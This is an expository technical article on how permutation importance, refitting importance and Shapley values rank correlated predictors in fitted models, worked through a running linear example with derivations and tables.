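# Shapley and Permutation Importance for Correlated Predictors, Compared with Accumulated-Effect Importance

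## What does an importance score measure, and why do correlated predictors make it ambiguous?

A variable importance score measures how much one input variable matters to the predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model. Analysts compute these scores for models too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. They use the scores to audit a model, decide which measurements are worth paying for, and look for clues about the process behind the data. The two main kinds are permutation importance and Shapley values. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's prediction error after an analyst shuffles the values of one input. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players; in machine learning, the inputs are the players. When inputs are correlated, different scores computed on the same model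 can rank them quite differently. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) proposes another family of scores for this case, built by adding up small local changes in the prediction.

### Fitted models and kinds of score

A model's inputs are its predictors, X1, X2 and so on. X_j is any one predictor, and X_-j is all the others together. A learning algorithm takes a table of past cases that records the predictors and the outcome Y, and returns a function f, the fitted model, that turns predictor values into a prediction. For a numerical outcome, f approximates the average of Y among cases with the given predictor values. Most importance calculations leave f unchanged and evaluate it at various combinations of predictor values. For refitting importance, also known as LOCO (leave one covariate out), the analyst instead trains the model again without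 X_j and records the loss of accuracy.

A local score describes a single prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application, while a global score describes the model's behaviour over the whole population. Model-specific scores rely on parts that only one class of model has, such as the coefficients of a linear regression. Model-agnostic scores need only the ability to evaluate f on chosen inputs. Molnar (2022) points out in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* that this makes different kinds of model easier to compare in practice. We can compare the permutation importances of a logistic regression and a decision tree, but not the regression's coefficients with the tree's splits.

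Global, model-agnostic scores can disagree even when predictors are uncorrelated, because some measure a predictor's contribution to the model's accuracy and others measure its effect on the predictions, right or wrong. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a boosted-tree model on 20 independent predictors and an outcome unrelated to any of them, with so little data that the model fitted noise. Every predictor the model used was important according to a Shapley-based score of the predictions. None was important according to permutation importance on fresh test data, because shuffling a noise variable does not reduce accuracy.

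A predictor may also act alone or in combination with others. Its main effect is its average effect on the prediction, without regard to the other predictors. Two predictors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and a predictor's total effect is its main effect together with all the interactions it takes part in. Molnar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the outcome

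Y = 3·X1 − 6·X2 + 12·X2·(1 if X3 ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise,

where the three predictors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of Y in X2 is −6 when X3 is negative and +6 when it is not. These slopes cancel on average, so the main effect of X2 is zero. Its total effect is large. With the other predictors held still, X2 moves the outcome with a variance of 36 × 1/3 = 12, against 9 × 1/3 = 3 for X1. For X1, which has no interactions, main and total effect agree.

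### Marginal and conditional sampling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer has 100 workers in two age groups and two bands of experience.

| | Under 10 years' experience | 30 years or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Aged 50–59 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The four inner cells show the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of age and experience occurs. The bottom row shows the marginal distribution of experience, which ignores age and splits 60 to 40. The row for each age group shows the conditional distribution of experience given that age. All the workers in their twenties are in the short band, but only 10 of the 50 workers in their fifties are. With each predictor coded as 0 or 1, the correlation is 0.82. If age and experience were independent, both age rows would have the same 60 to 40 split as the bottom row.

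These distributions matter because many importance calculations remove a predictor's value and compute what f predicts without it. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so the analyst has to substitute another one.

Marginal sampling draws the substitute from the marginal distribution, which in the example gives every worker in their twenties a 40 per cent chance of thirty years' experience. On average, 20 of the 100 rows then describe people who cannot exist. Molnar uses the same impossible person, aged 20 with 30 years in the profession. Such rows lie outside the data envelope, the region of predictor combinations that contains the training data, so evaluating f there is extrapolation. Conditional sampling draws the substitute from the row that matches the worker's age, so all the resulting rows are realistic. But the substitute then restores much of what the analyst meant to remove,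 because for a worker in their twenties the new value is always the same as the old one.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the two schemes by how the substitute for X_j is distributed. Under marginal sampling, the substitute has the distribution of X_j and is independent of both X_-j and Y. Under conditional sampling, it has the distribution of X_j given X_-j and is independent of Y given X_-j. The schemes coincide if X_j is independent of X_-j. Correlation measures only linear dependence, and Molnar and colleagues warn that two predictors with near-zero correlation can still depend strongly on each other.

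The choice between marginal and conditional sampling is often described in terms from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Marginal sampling is "true to the model" because it isolates how f reacts to one predictor, while conditional sampling is "true to the data" because it preserves the way predictors occur together. When *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) replaced marginal sampling with an approximate conditional scheme that drew values from similar cases, the rankings changed moderately overall, and most for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude. The paper recommends reporting both versions when correlation is strong.

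### Three questions behind one word

Reporting both versions helps only a reader who knows what each is for. Someone who asks about "importance" may want to know any of at least three things.

To measure how strongly f responds to X_j, one changes X_j, holds the other predictors fixed and observes how the prediction changes. The response is zero when f does not depend on X_j anywhere, a condition that Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) call the global functional null in *Null importance*. This condition does not depend on the joint distribution of X_j and the other predictors.

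An importance score can measure the information X_j provides that the other predictors do not. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give the example of a model that predicts promotion from age and accumulated wealth. Wealth is correlated with age, so one may want to know how much the model relies on information available only from wealth. They propose shuffling wealth among people of the same age, which is conditional sampling. In a similar example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor wants to know whether a biomarker is strictly necessary for the best possible prediction of a disease. A biomarker closely associated with the disease may still be unnecessary if the other measurements already contain the information it would add.

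The number of rooms in a house and its floor area both help to predict its price, but much of the information they provide is the same. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, use this example to argue that no single treatment of the overlap is right for every purpose. An analyst interested in unique contributions may want to give both predictors lower scores, while one interested in predictive usefulness may not, since either predictor would be useful. A score that counts only unique information assigns the overlap to neither predictor, one that rates each predictor by itself counts it twice, and Shapley values split it between them.

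When the predictors are independent and the model is simple enough, these different senses of importance reduce to a single number. An example is f = b1·X1 + b2·X2, where the predictors are independent with variance 1 and f is the best possible prediction of Y.

- Varying X1 alone moves the prediction with variance b1².
- Losing X1 leaves b2·X2 as the best remaining prediction, and the squared error grows by b1².
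- The predictors share nothing, so the variance of f is b1² + b2², and the part due to X1 is b1².

If the two predictors instead have a nonzero correlation r, the response of f to X1 does not change, and the variance of b1·X1 is still b1². But losing X1 now reduces the explained variance by less than b1² (unless b1 is zero), because X2 partly predicts X1. The variance of f becomes b1² + b2² + 2·r·b1·b2. The last term belongs to both predictors, and the algebra does not assign it to either.

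Importance measures can disagree even when predictors are independent. Ewald et al. and Raskutti et al. both give the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it perfectly. The outcome has variance 1/4. Each flip's unique contribution, given the other, is the full 1/4, while the Shapley division splits the variance evenly and gives each flip 1/8. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) write that measures of stand-alone, unique and Shapley-divided predictive value agree only in very special cases, such as additive models (those without interactions) with independent predictors.

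In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the three questions led to three different lists of relevant predictors, none of them due to computational error. The linear model used two correlated predictors, X2 and X3. Both were relevant under marginal permutation importance. Under conditional permutation importance, only X3 was relevant, the one that also contributed unique information about the outcome. Under a Shapley-type score with conditional sampling, every predictor was relevant, including one the model did not use.

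In real data the disagreement is less clear-cut, and an analyst may not recognise its cause. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals, with 12 predictors and a test R² of 0.90. Permutation importance and refitting importance both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six, but in different orders. Ewald and colleagues argue that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time, so averaging the two rankings would not resolve the disagreement.

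The decision at hand can settle which measure to use. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend measures of unique information for deciding whether to pay for an additional measurement, and Shapley measures for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same underlying thing. Chen and colleagues contrast a refused loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant needs to know which changes would alter the output of the bank's model. The biologist, who is ranking genes for further tests, cares little about the particular model and would prefer to spread credit across all the informative correlated genes.

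### What a score does not say about causes

An importance score alone does not support the causal reading that the biologist's case invites. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with the history of scurvy. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption among sailors would suggest that citrus prevents the disease, yet boiled citrus juice did not protect them. The regression left out the active cause, vitamin C, which boiling degrades. An importance score computed on that regression would describe it correctly and still mislead a ship's surgeon. Adding vitamin C to the data and the model would probably have led to better advice, but changing the importance score could not have done so.

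Importance scores can also mislead about causes because a model trained to predict uses any association that helps, including associations with the outcome's own consequences. Molnar and colleagues simulated five predictors, three of which did not cause the outcome, and fitted a linear model. The model explained 94 per cent of the variance, and all five coefficients had nearly the same size, between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value. Because a model can rely on predictors that are not causes, Zhu and Apley aim to measure only the direct effect of each predictor on f, meaning its mathematical effect on the fitted model's predictions.

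### A running example

A model with three predictors is enough to show how the scores differ:

f = b1·X1 + b2·X2 + b3·X3.

Each predictor follows a standard normal distribution. X1 and X2 have correlation r, and X3 is independent of both. Zhu and Apley compare importance measures on this model for a range of coefficients and correlations. The main example here has coefficients b = (1, 0, 0.5) and r = 0.9, so f = X1 + 0.5·X3. Because the coefficient of X2 is zero, changing X2 never changes a prediction.

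The variance of f is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. X3 alone accounts for 0.25 of that 1.25, or 20 per cent. X2 alone can be used to estimate X1 as 0.9·X2, which accounts for 0.81, or 65 per cent. X2 therefore predicts the model's output much better than X3 does, even though X3 is in the formula and X2 is not. But X2 adds no information about f once X1 and X3 are known. X1, the largest term in the model, is mostly replaceable, because only 0.19 of its variance remains once X2 is known.

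An importance score could give X1 full credit for its coefficient and X2 none. It could also give X1 less credit because X2 could replace most of it, or give X2 some credit because it carries so much of the same information. More data would not help us choose between these answers, because we already know the formula for f and the distribution of the predictors completely in this example.

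## How does permutation importance treat correlated predictors?

Permutation importance has a marginal and a conditional version, and they rank the predictors differently in the running example, where f = X1 + 0.5·X3 and X1 has a correlation of 0.9 with X2. The marginal version shuffles X1 freely, which gives it four times the score of X3. The conditional version shuffles X1 only among cases with similar values of X2, which gives it a lower score than X3. Both results follow from simple algebra, so the disagreement is about which one an analyst should want.

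### How the shuffling works

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 as part of the random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the training data, which leaves out roughly a third of the cases. These out-of-bag cases serve as fresh test data for that tree. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, set out the calculation for a forest that sorts cases into classes:

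1. For each tree, compute the share of its out-of-bag cases that it classifies correctly.
2. Shuffle the values of X_j among those cases, leave every other column alone, and compute the share again.
3. Subtract the second share from the first. A tree that never splits on X_j contributes zero.
4. Average the differences over all trees.

For a numerical outcome, the score is the rise in squared error. Software packages compute the score differently. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, proved that the main implementations converge to different quantities, so more data do not remove the differences.

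*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines permutation importance for any fitted model, not only for trees, using two errors. The original error is the expected loss of f on a case from the population. The switched error is the expected loss of f when X_j comes from one case and everything else comes from a second, independent case. The importance of X_j is either the ratio of the switched error to the original error or the difference between them. Both forms rank the predictors of a given model in the same order, because the original error is the same for all of them. The formulas below use the difference.

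A single shuffle of n cases produces n new combinations of predictor values, and another shuffle would give a slightly different score. Analysts can reduce this randomness by averaging over repeated shuffles, or remove it by pairing every case with the X_j value of every other case. For 1,000 cases, pairing them all takes 999,000 predictions per predictor. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* describes a method that takes only 1,000, because it splits the data in half and swaps the X_j values between the halves. The all-pairs and split-half methods are both unbiased for a model fixed in advance.

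Breiman's version uses held-out cases, but model-agnostic versions often use the training error, which Zhu and Apley say is done to reduce computation. The choice matters when a model has fitted noise, because shuffling a noise predictor then raises the training error. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proves that an analyst can still train and score a model on the same data if the model class is simple enough for the sample size. Held-out data are safer for a very flexible model and a small sample.

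### Free shuffling in a linear model

Take a linear model f = b1·X1 + b2·X2 + … and suppose that Y equals f plus noise that is independent of the predictors. Let X_j′ be the shuffled value, drawn by marginal sampling. Only one term of f changes, so the new error is

Y − f(X_j′, X_-j) = noise + b_j·(X_j − X_j′).

The noise is uncorrelated with the second term. The expected squared error therefore rises by

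b_j²·E[(X_j − X_j′)²] = 2·b_j²·Var(X_j).

The factor of 2 appears because the original and permuted values both vary. Replacing X_j with its mean would give b_j²·Var(X_j). For predictors with variance 1, the score is 2·b_j², which does not depend on r because the other predictors' terms cancel. In the running example, the scores are 2 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.5 for X3 at every value of r.

Similarly, *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that in any additive model, a predictor that enters only through its own term f_j gets a score of 2·Var[f_j(X_j)]. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the property that Zhu and Apley call additive recovery. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that the linear formula also holds, averaged over shuffles, on the training data of any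 least-squares fit, even if the true relationship is not linear. The cross-term still vanishes because least-squares residuals are always uncorrelated with the predictors.

The score does not depend on r only if the coefficients stay the same as r changes. Gregorutti and colleagues also work out what happens if each predictor's correlation with the outcome stays the same instead. Suppose Y has variance 1, and X1 and X2 each have correlation t with Y and correlation c with each other. The best linear model then gives each of them the coefficient t/(1 + c), and each scores 2·t²/(1 + c)². With t = 0.6, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.20 as c rises from 0 to 0.9. An independent predictor whose correlation with Y is 0.4 scores 0.32 at every value of c, so it ranks below X1 and X2 when c is 0 but above them when c is 0.9.

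Gregorutti and colleagues attribute this fall in the score to the unshuffled predictor, which carries similar information and so limits how much shuffling harms the predictions. In their formula, however, the score falls because the fitted coefficients are smaller. If the coefficients do not change, a correlated predictor does not lower the score.

The derivation also assumes that f is linear everywhere, including at the predictor combinations that free shuffling creates outside the data envelope. A flexible model fitted to the same data may behave quite differently there.

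### Shuffling within groups

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation to preserve the correlations that free shuffling breaks. Their method changes only the second step of the algorithm. The analyst first chooses which predictors to condition on, for example all those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with X_j. For each tree, the method takes the cutpoints where the tree split these predictors and extends them across the whole range of the data to form a grid. It then shuffles the values of X_j only within each cell.

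In the earlier example of 100 workers, shuffling experience within age groups disturbs the data less than shuffling it freely. Free shuffling puts 48 per cent of workers in a different band, on average. Shuffling within age groups moves nobody in their twenties and 32 per cent of those in their fifties, which makes 16 per cent overall, a third as many. The correlation between age and experience is 0.82, so 1 − r² is also a third.

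The same factor appears in the running example. Because X1 and X2 are normal with variance 1, we can write X1 = r·X2 + e, where e is independent of X2 and has variance 1 − r². Shuffling X1 among cases with the same X2 leaves r·X2 as it was and replaces e with an independent copy e′. The prediction changes by b1·(e′ − e), and the expected squared error rises by

2·b1²·(1 − r²).

With r = 0.9, the score of X1 is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. X3 is independent of the other predictors, so its score stays at 0.5, although its coefficient is half that of X1.

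| Correlation r | X1, free shuffling | X1, conditional shuffling | X3, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The order of X1 and X3 reverses when r passes 0.87. With more than two correlated predictors, r² is replaced by the share of X_j's variance that all the others together predict. That share can be large even when no pair is strongly correlated.

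Strobl and colleagues justify conditional shuffling by comparing it to a hypothesis test. Free shuffling preserves the joint distribution of the data only if X_j is independent of both Y and the other predictors. A positive score could therefore come from X_j's dependence on the other predictors, which is not what the analyst wants to detect. Conditional shuffling preserves the joint distribution as long as X_j is independent of Y given the other predictors.

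This argument applies better to random forests than to a known linear formula. In the running example, X2 is strongly correlated with both X1 and the outcome, but its marginal score is zero because f does not use it. A forest trained on such data will often split on X2 as a stand-in for X1, which gives X2 a positive score. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* describes this behaviour as "not outright wrong", since several concepts of importance exist for correlated predictors, but warns that it may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

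Strobl and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated datasets with twelve predictors. The first four were correlated at 0.9 with one another, and the rest were independent. X1 and X2 had coefficients of 5, while the independent X5 and X6 had coefficients of −5. Under free shuffling, the forests gave the correlated predictors much higher scores than their coefficients warranted. Conditional shuffling brought the scores of X1 and X2 almost level with those of X5 and X6.

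The formula predicts that exact conditional shuffling of the true linear function would give X1 13 per cent of the score of X5, because only 13 per cent of the variance of X1 remains once its three correlates are known. The scores were probably nearly equal because two departures from those conditions offset each other: the grids were too coarse to hold the correlates fixed, and the forests relied too much on correlated predictors. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the method as "more partial", meaning closer to a measure that holds the other predictors fixed, and treat a threshold in the algorithm as a setting that makes the score more partial or more marginal. In practice, a conditional score can lie anywhere between the values the two formulas give.

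### The compensation effect and refitting

Hooker and Mentch call the fall in the score the compensation effect, because correlated predictors make up for the one removed. Refitting importance, which retrains the model without a predictor, shows this effect most directly. Without X1, the best model in the running example is 0.9·X2 + 0.5·X3. The coefficient of X2 rises from 0 to 0.9, and the expected squared error rises by only 0.19, which is the variance of X1 − 0.9·X2 and exactly half the conditional permutation score.

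The two scores match because 0.9·X2 is also the best estimate of X1 from the other predictors. In a linear model, refitting without X1 gives the same predictions as keeping the old model and filling in that estimate. Conditional permutation instead fills in a random draw around the estimate, and the added randomness doubles the error. Hooker and Mentch prove more generally that, apart from a term that is negligible in large samples, conditional permutation and several forms of refitting all give proportional scores for least-squares models whose predictors are linearly related. Each score is proportional to b_j² times the variance of X_j that the other predictors don't explain.

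Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, relate both kinds of score to quantities in an ordinary regression table. Free shuffling ranks predictors of equal variance by the size of their coefficients, while refitting ranks them by their t-statistics (the coefficient divided by its standard error). In the running example, with 101 cases and a noise variance of 1, the t-statistic is about 4.4 for X1 and 5.0 for X3. The larger t-statistic for X3 means that the data determine its coefficient more precisely relative to its size, not that X3 has the larger effect.

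Compensation can also hide a large contribution that two predictors share. If the coefficients change to b = (1, 1, 0.5) and r stays at 0.9, dropping either X1 or X2 alone and refitting raises the mean squared error by 0.19, less than the 0.25 for X3. Dropping X1 and X2 together raises it by Var(X1 + X2) = 3.8, twenty times the increase from dropping either one alone.

Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs of predictors jointly as a check, since one-at-a-time scores do not measure the joint loss. They also suggest correcting each score by dividing it by the factor that shrank it. In the running example, dividing the refitting score of 0.19 by 1 − r² = 0.19 gives 1, the squared coefficient of X1. The correction is exact only for linear models, and when the correlation is very strong, the divisor is so close to zero that small estimation errors become large ones.

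### The link to total indices

The connection between conditional permutation and refitting extends beyond linear models through the total index, a measure from the study of computer simulations. The total index of X_j is the variance of f that remains, on average, when every other predictor is fixed. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use an equivalent definition:

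total index = ½·E[(f(X_j′, X_-j) − f(X_j, X_-j))²],

where X_j′ is a conditional draw given X_-j. The factor of ½ cancels the doubling that comes from comparing two random values. Drawing X_j′ from its marginal distribution instead gives a marginally sampled counterpart, which is zero only if f does not depend on X_j. For X1 in the running example, the total index is 0.19 and its counterpart is 1.

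Their Proposition 3 assumes squared loss and a model whose predictions always equal Y. Such a model has no error before shuffling, so its permutation importance is the average squared change in its predictions. Conditional permutation importance is therefore twice the total index, and marginal permutation importance is twice that index's marginally sampled counterpart.

Both versions therefore measure total effects, including interactions. In the earlier interaction example from Molnar and colleagues, X2 had a main effect of zero and a total effect of 12. Because the predictors were independent, X2 has a permutation importance of 24 in a perfect model under either version.

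The result does not require perfect prediction. It still holds when Y is noisy, as long as f is the true average of Y for given predictor values, because the noise is then uncorrelated with any change in the prediction. It can fail when the model is bad. Suppose that Y = X1, where X1 is standard normal, and that the model has the sign wrong, so that f = −X1. Shuffling X1 reduces the average squared error from 4 to 2, so the permutation importance is −2, although twice the index is +2. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* attributes such results to models that do worse with the predictor's actual values than with random ones.

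Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion explain in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) that refitting importance estimates the total index itself. For squared loss, conditional permutation importance is therefore twice the refitting score, even in nonlinear models, if the full and refitted models both predict as well as their predictors allow. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to marginal permutation because, as Bénard and colleagues showed, it combines the total index with two other terms that mislead under correlation. In the running example, twice the total index makes up 0.38 of X1's marginal score of 2. The other 1.62 comes from variation in X1 that X2 can predict, and the disagreement about permutation importance is over whether that part belongs to X1.

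### Is the lower score an underestimate?

Zhu and Apley regard the fall from 2 to 0.38 as underestimation. Increasing X1 by one unit changes the prediction by b1 regardless of the correlation, yet the conditional score approaches zero as r approaches 1. An analyst could then conclude that X3 matters more than X1 and X2 even if X3's coefficient is far smaller. Zhu and Apley consider this problem as serious as the extrapolation that leads Hooker and Mentch to reject free shuffling.

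Low scores for a whole group of correlated predictors can also lead to bad decisions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression*, describe a program that randomly changes a set of constructed predictors to improve it, while protecting the important ones. They warn that refitting importance may underrate several correlated predictors at once, because each can make up for the loss of another. The program could then leave them all exposed to harmful changes.

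The opposite view is that 0.38 is correct, since X1 adds little once X2 is known. Strobl and colleagues support this view with a study of hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. Once the severity of illness is known, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of mortality. However, a well-fitted linear model would give the complication rate a coefficient near zero, so its marginal score would also be near zero. The two versions differ more clearly for a predictor like X1, which the model uses heavily although another predictor could replace most of it.

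*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) faults marginal permutation because a redundant predictor's importance does not collapse as the correlation approaches 1. Zhu and Apley, however, do not want the importance to collapse. Bladen and colleagues take no side. They distinguish predictive sensitivity, which is how much the predictions suffer when a predictor's values change, from model necessity, which is how much accuracy is lost when the predictor is unavailable and the model can adapt. The conditional score underestimates predictive sensitivity but not model necessity.

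Suppose X1 comes from a sensor. If the sensor starts returning random readings with the usual spread and nobody notices, the model's expected squared error rises by 2. If the operator removes the sensor and retrains the model, the error rises by only 0.19. The first figure can help the operator decide how closely to monitor the sensor, and the second whether it is worth paying for.

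## How do Shapley values divide credit among correlated predictors?

Refitting importance leaves most of the variance in the running example unassigned. The scores are 0.19 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.25 for X3, which add up to 0.44, while the variance of f is 1.25. The missing 0.81 is the part X1 and X2 share, which refitting assigns to neither. Shapley values divide this shared part by adding the predictors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each predictor's contribution across the orders.

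### The game and its formula

Suppose one consultant could earn 100 alone and another could earn 80, but their skills overlap so much that together they would earn only 100. If the first consultant starts, the first contributes 100 and the second adds 0. If the second starts, the second contributes 80 and the first adds 20. Their Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 60 for the first and 40 for the second.

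A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the payout v(S) that each subset S of players can achieve. When the players are d predictors, the Shapley value of X_j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other predictors, and |S| is the number of predictors in S. The first bracket is the share of all d! orderings in which exactly the members of S come before X_j. The second is what X_j contributes when added to S. With three predictors, X_j comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, after one of the other two predictors, so each single-predictor subset has a weight of 1/6.

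Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give four:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to the payout of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who contribute equally to every subset get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
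- **Additivity:** a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's values in each.

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that, for a model with several outputs, these axioms require a separate Shapley calculation for each output. But the axioms do not determine the value function, which defines what each subset of predictors is worth, and the treatment of correlated predictors depends on which value function is chosen.

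### Two value functions

The best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning explains one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named it SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, although *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) lists earlier work on the same idea. For a case with predictor values x, Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction f(x) and the average prediction among the predictors. The value of a subset S is the prediction we would expect if we knew only x_S, the values of the predictors in S. To calculate it, the analyst has to fill in values for the absent predictors, X_-S.

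The marginal value function fills them in by marginal sampling:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_-S)].

The absent predictors come together from a random member of the population, so they keep their correlations with one another but lose those with the known predictors. The conditional value function keeps both:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

When we treat experience as unknown for a worker in their twenties from the earlier example, the marginal value averages the model's predictions for short and long experience, with weights of 60 and 40 per cent. The conditional value uses only the prediction for short experience, because nobody in their twenties has long experience.

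The name SHAP covers both the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define it with the conditional value function, but they assume independent predictors to simplify the computation, which turns it into the marginal one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, also defaults to marginal sampling in its recent releases. A reader of a SHAP plot therefore needs to know how the software filled in the absent predictors. Gnasso treats the marginal version as measuring the effect of intervening on a predictor, and the conditional version as measuring the information the predictor carries about the prediction.

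### The running example, subset by subset

In f = X1 + 0.5·X3, the independent predictor X3 adds 0.5·x3 to the expected prediction whichever subset of predictors it joins, so its Shapley value is 0.5·x3 under either value function. X3 also does not affect the contributions of X1 and X2, so their Shapley values can be computed from the four subsets of {X1, X2}.

| Known predictors | Marginal value | Conditional value |
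|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| X1 only | x1 | x1 |
| X2 only | 0 | 0.9·x2 |
| X1 and X2 | x1 | x1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row, where we know X2 but not X1. Conditional sampling uses the correlation to estimate X1 as 0.9·x2, while marginal sampling draws X1 without using x2.

X1 comes before X2 in half of the orderings and after it in the other half. The marginal Shapley values are therefore

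X1: ½·(x1 − 0) + ½·(x1 − 0) = x1

X2: ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(x1 − x1) = 0.

In any linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the distance of x_j from its mean, as Lundberg and Lee show. Here the means are zero, so it is simply b_j·x_j. The conditional Shapley values are

X1: ½·(x1 − 0) + ½·(x1 − 0.9·x2) = x1 − 0.45·x2

X2: ½·(0.9·x2 − 0) + ½·(x1 − x1) = 0.45·x2.

Both pairs add up to x1, as efficiency requires. But the conditional version gives credit to X2, which f does not contain. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because adding X2 to the empty subset changes the conditional value, so X2 is not a dummy in the conditional game. Whether X2 should receive credit is a separate, disputed question.

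The conditional values can also have unexpected signs. When x1 = 0.4, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the model predicts 0.4. The marginal Shapley values are 0.4 for X1 and 0 for X2, while the conditional values are −0.05 and 0.45. X1 gets a negative conditional value even though it is above average and has a positive coefficient. When X1 comes first in the ordering, it raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.4. When X2 comes first, it raises the expected prediction to 0.9. X1 is lower than expected given X2, so adding it then lowers the prediction by 0.5. The average of +0.4 and −0.5 is −0.05.

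### From single predictions to global scores

A local Shapley value describes one case. Averaging these values over all cases doesn't give a useful global score, because positive and negative values cancel. In each case, the values add up to f(x) minus the average prediction. That difference has a mean of zero, so, as Zhu and Apley point out, the averaged values must also add up to zero. In the running example, each average is zero.

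Analysts therefore average the absolute values or the squares. With squares, the marginal scores in the running example are 1 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.25 for X3. The conditional score of X1 is

E[(X1 − 0.45·X2)²] = 1 − 2·0.45·0.9 + 0.45² = 0.3925.

The conditional score is 0.45² = 0.2025 for X2 and again 0.25 for X3. For other correlations r, Zhu and Apley give the conditional scores as 1 − 3r²/4 for X1 and r²/4 for X2. Both approach 0.25 as r approaches 1, so the scores of all three predictors would approach equality.

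A predictor's conditional score can also depend on the coefficient of a predictor correlated with it. If b2 changes from 0 to −1 and r stays at 0.9, the local value of X1 becomes 0.55·x1 − 0.45·x2, and its mean square falls to 0.06. That is less than a quarter of X3's score, although X1's coefficient is still twice X3's. The marginal score of X1 stays at 1.

The choice between absolute values and squares can also affect the ranking. Suppose one predictor shifts every prediction by 1, up or down, while another shifts one prediction in ten by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The first has the larger mean absolute value (1 against 0.5), but the second has the larger mean square (2.5 against 1).

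Neither kind of average keeps the efficiency property. The conditional mean squares add up to 0.845, less than the variance of f, which is 1.25. The marginal mean squares add up to 1.25 here, but only because the coefficient of X2 is zero. With coefficients of (1, 1, 0.5), they would add up to 2.25, while the variance of f would be 4.05.

### Shapley effects divide the variance

To get global scores with a meaningful total, one can define the game for the whole population from the start. The value of a subset is then the variance of f that its members explain:

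v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]).

The resulting Shapley values are called Shapley effects. Art Owen proposed the measure in 2014 for independent inputs to computer simulations. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016), Song, Nelson and Staum named it and analysed it for dependent inputs. Statisticians have used the same calculation in linear regression since 1980 to divide R², the share of variance explained, among correlated predictors.

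In the running example, X1 alone explains all of its own variance of 1, X2 alone explains 0.81 of it, and the two together still explain 1. These are nearly the proportions of the two consultants' earnings. The Shapley effects are

X1: ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0.81) = 0.595

X2: ½·(0.81 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.405

X3: 0.25,

and their sum is exactly 1.25. X1 keeps the 0.19 that only it can explain, and the shared 0.81 splits evenly. For other correlations, Owen and Prieur give the effects of X1 and X2 as 1 − r²/2 and r²/2.

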